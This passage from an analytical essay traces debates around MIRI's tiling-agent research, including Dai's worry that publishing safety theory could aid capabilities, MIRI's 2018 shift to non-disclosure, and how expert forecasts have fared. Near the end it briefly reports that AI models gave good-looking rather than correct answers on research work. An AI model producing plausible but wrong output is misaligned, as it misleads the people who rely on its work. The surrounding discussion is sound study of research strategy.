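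But Soares also thought that a serious design flaw would most likely stop the system from working. Developers would find and fix such flaws for their own reasons, as Steinhardt expected. The case for early theory therefore depends on the flaws that don't stop an AI from working well.

### Dai's worry about publicity

The draft paper on tiling agents was partly meant to recruit mathematicians to work on the Löbian obstacle. Dai suggested that the obstacle looked like a capability problem and wondered whether it was "really a good idea to publicize the problem". If he was right about capability, MIRI was recruiting people to help remove an obstacle to the kind of AI it feared.

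Fallenstein worried that a solution might help somebody build AI, and that interesting theoretical work might attract more people to the field whether or not it produced a solution. The second danger worried Fallenstein more, but seemed less important than the danger of starting too late to make progress in time. Fallenstein later asked Dai to spell out his argument against publishing, and Dai apologised for not yet having written a longer reply.

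The disagreement depends on how much publishing would speed up the safety theory compared with dangerous AI. Suppose, for illustration, that dangerous AI is 20 years away and a theory able to make it safe is 22 years away. If publishing brings the theory forward by four years and the AI by one, the theory arrives in year 18, a year before the AI, and publishing prevents a disaster. If publishing brings both forward by four years, the AI still arrives two years before the theory, and the disaster comes four years sooner. Publishing is likely to have something like the first result if the theory is needed only for safety, but it could have either result if the theory is also needed for capability.

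Christiano, who discussed the same worry with Dai, thought AI progress was probably very good for people already alive and modestly bad for the average person in the far future. Ignoring the effect on researchers' reputations, he found it plausible that publishing theory did net harm. But he argued that researchers who cared about safety did only a tiny share of good AI research, so their papers would hardly speed up the field, and good papers would make others take them much more seriously. Counting that benefit, he thought the case for publishing was fairly clear, though he admitted that his reasoning might be self-serving.

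Publishing a theory also makes AI safer only if developers can use it. In the October 2013 strategy conversation (MIRI 2014), Yudkowsky had little hope of approaching an arbitrary AI project shortly before it succeeded and handing over results that would make its system safe. He thought the project would need to have worked with safety in mind from the beginning. Steinhardt thought this was more a matter of degree, and that developers could add safety later if researchers had done more of the technical work beforehand. On Yudkowsky's view, then, a published theory would do little to make systems safer when they are built by the most careless developers, whom Dai would least want to help.

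### MIRI stops publishing by default

Five years later MIRI moved much closer to Dai's position. Nate Soares (2018) announced in *2018 update our new research directions* that MIRI would keep most of its results private unless it explicitly decided to release them.

He explained the policy with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. For a number between 3.9 and 4.1, it gives a square root between about 1.97 and 2.03. Users can see how large the error could be, but the method does not make computers any faster, so publishing it could not speed up AI. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, even though a programmer can build a network that recognises cats without thinking much about probability.

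MIRI would want to share a theory of self-trust as widely as possible if it only supplied guarantees, as interval arithmetic does. But such a theory might also give people new ideas for building AI, as probability theory did. Soares thought it very difficult to tell in advance which kind of insight MIRI would find.

He based the policy on the chance that these concepts would help, not on the claim that capable AI requires them. He wrote that humanity "doesn't need coherent versions of these concepts" to reach general AI, any more than evolution did.

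Soares also had a practical reason. MIRI's researchers had been avoiding ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through, and they reported thinking more freely in meetings where everyone had agreed to keep the discussion private. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, recalled in the same post that MIRI had earlier "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it. Two years after the paper appeared, Soares wrote that machine learning researchers were not using it. That is one result over a short period, but it suggests that Christiano was right that such papers would do little to speed up the field.

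Soares expected secrecy to make it much harder for MIRI to recruit researchers, raise money and get useful criticism. His own reported solution to the original tiling problem is an example. He said he would describe it in a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually", and a MIRI fundraising post also listed the paper as forthcoming. Until other people can read the solution, they cannot check that it works or judge whether it would help anyone build AI, so the announcement alone does little to settle the dispute between Dai and Fallenstein.

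Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said in Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that the experiment seemed useful, if only because it would generate data about the consequences of such a step. The drawbacks should be visible, but the benefits are much harder to observe, because outsiders cannot distinguish an organisation that is withholding a dangerous idea from one that has not had any.

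Soares himself noted that the worry mattered less if general AI was close. Ideas like MIRI's would take years to influence how people build AI, and deep learning might produce general AI first. Since 2018 deep learning has advanced a great deal without them, so the danger that theory would provide a missing ingredient now looks smaller than it did to Dai.

### From research to outreach

In 2018 Soares also wrote that MIRI's strength was research and that other groups were better placed to do outreach. The *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* announced a shift towards policy and outreach. One reader welcomed it, reasoning that researchers were very unlikely to solve alignment fast enough at the current pace of AI progress, so if they could not speed up, somebody had to slow AI down.

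This change is poor evidence that theories of self-trust are irrelevant to safety. People can believe a theory is necessary and still stop relying on it because they do not expect to finish it in time. Fallenstein had weighed the danger of not finishing in time against the danger Dai raised.

Yudkowsky and Soares predicted in 2025 that AIs would improve themselves once they could, and they did not make this conditional on anyone solving the Löbian obstacle. Demski, whose tiling theorem appeared the same year, rejects the suggestion that work on tiling was meant to let an AI solve its own alignment problem. He sees its central aim as understanding when one agent can justifiably trust another. On that view, the theory could be useful even if no AI ever needs it, because people also have to decide when to trust an AI.

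Demski also gave a reason to doubt that AI would soon do this research for people. When he was looking for collaborators, he found that AI models were worse than useless for the work, because they produced good-looking answers rather than correct ones. Better models and computer-checked proofs should reduce that problem.

### How the predictions have fared

Some of these judgements were forecasts about what AI would look like, and people can now check them. In the conversation that MIRI released, Muehlhauser forecast a "massive kluge". He was right that machine learning would lead and that developers would not design their systems for safety from the ground up, but today's leading models depend more on one general method, training very large networks, than he suggested. Sinick was right that experiment would guide the field. He also guessed that the first general AI would have many specialised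 modules, as he thought human minds did, but developers have not needed to design their models that way.

Dewey's forecast that AI arriving soon would resemble the machine learning of 2017 has held up well. Developers have only partly adopted his preferred alternative, training AI on human reasoning. They train models on human writing and human judgements, but they also reward models for completing tasks, whether or not a person would approve of each step in the reasoning. Dewey halved his estimate for MIRI's research because he expected training on human reasoning to make that research largely unnecessary. To the extent that developers have not trained AI that way, the unhalved estimate is the better guide to what he would have concluded.

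These forecasts are all about how people would build AI, so they don't test whether an AI's goals will survive a long series of rewrites. The same experts disagreed just as much about that. In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky told Steinhardt that statistical testing could not give people even 90% confidence in a superintelligence. Nobody has a superintelligence to check this claim against, and being right about neural networks doesn't make someone a reliable judge of it.

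Some of these opinions are also not independent of each other. Sinick, who said he had no first-hand knowledge of AI, relied on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and three graduate students in machine learning for his view that the field had made little progress towards general intelligence. Steinhardt replied in the thread that he was probably one of the three students, and that "zero progress" was too strong. Counting Sinick and Steinhardt as separate sceptics would therefore probably count Steinhardt's opinion twice. Christiano and Fallenstein had both worked on the problem at MIRI's workshops, so their agreement that it was worth studying is not independent either.

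Laboratories have built capable AI without solving the Löbian obstacle, so expert opinion now adds little on whether capability requires a solution. On safety, the experts' reasons deserve more weight than how many of them took each side. Dewey's reasoning still supports a small research programme, since even a one in ten chance of significant help is worth pursuing when hardly anyone else will fund it.

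Dai's worry could return in a different form if researchers found a practical method for deciding when to trust an AI's work on its successor. The method would relieve the bottleneck of human review, so laboratories would want it for speed as well as safety. The researchers would again have to consider who else would use it.
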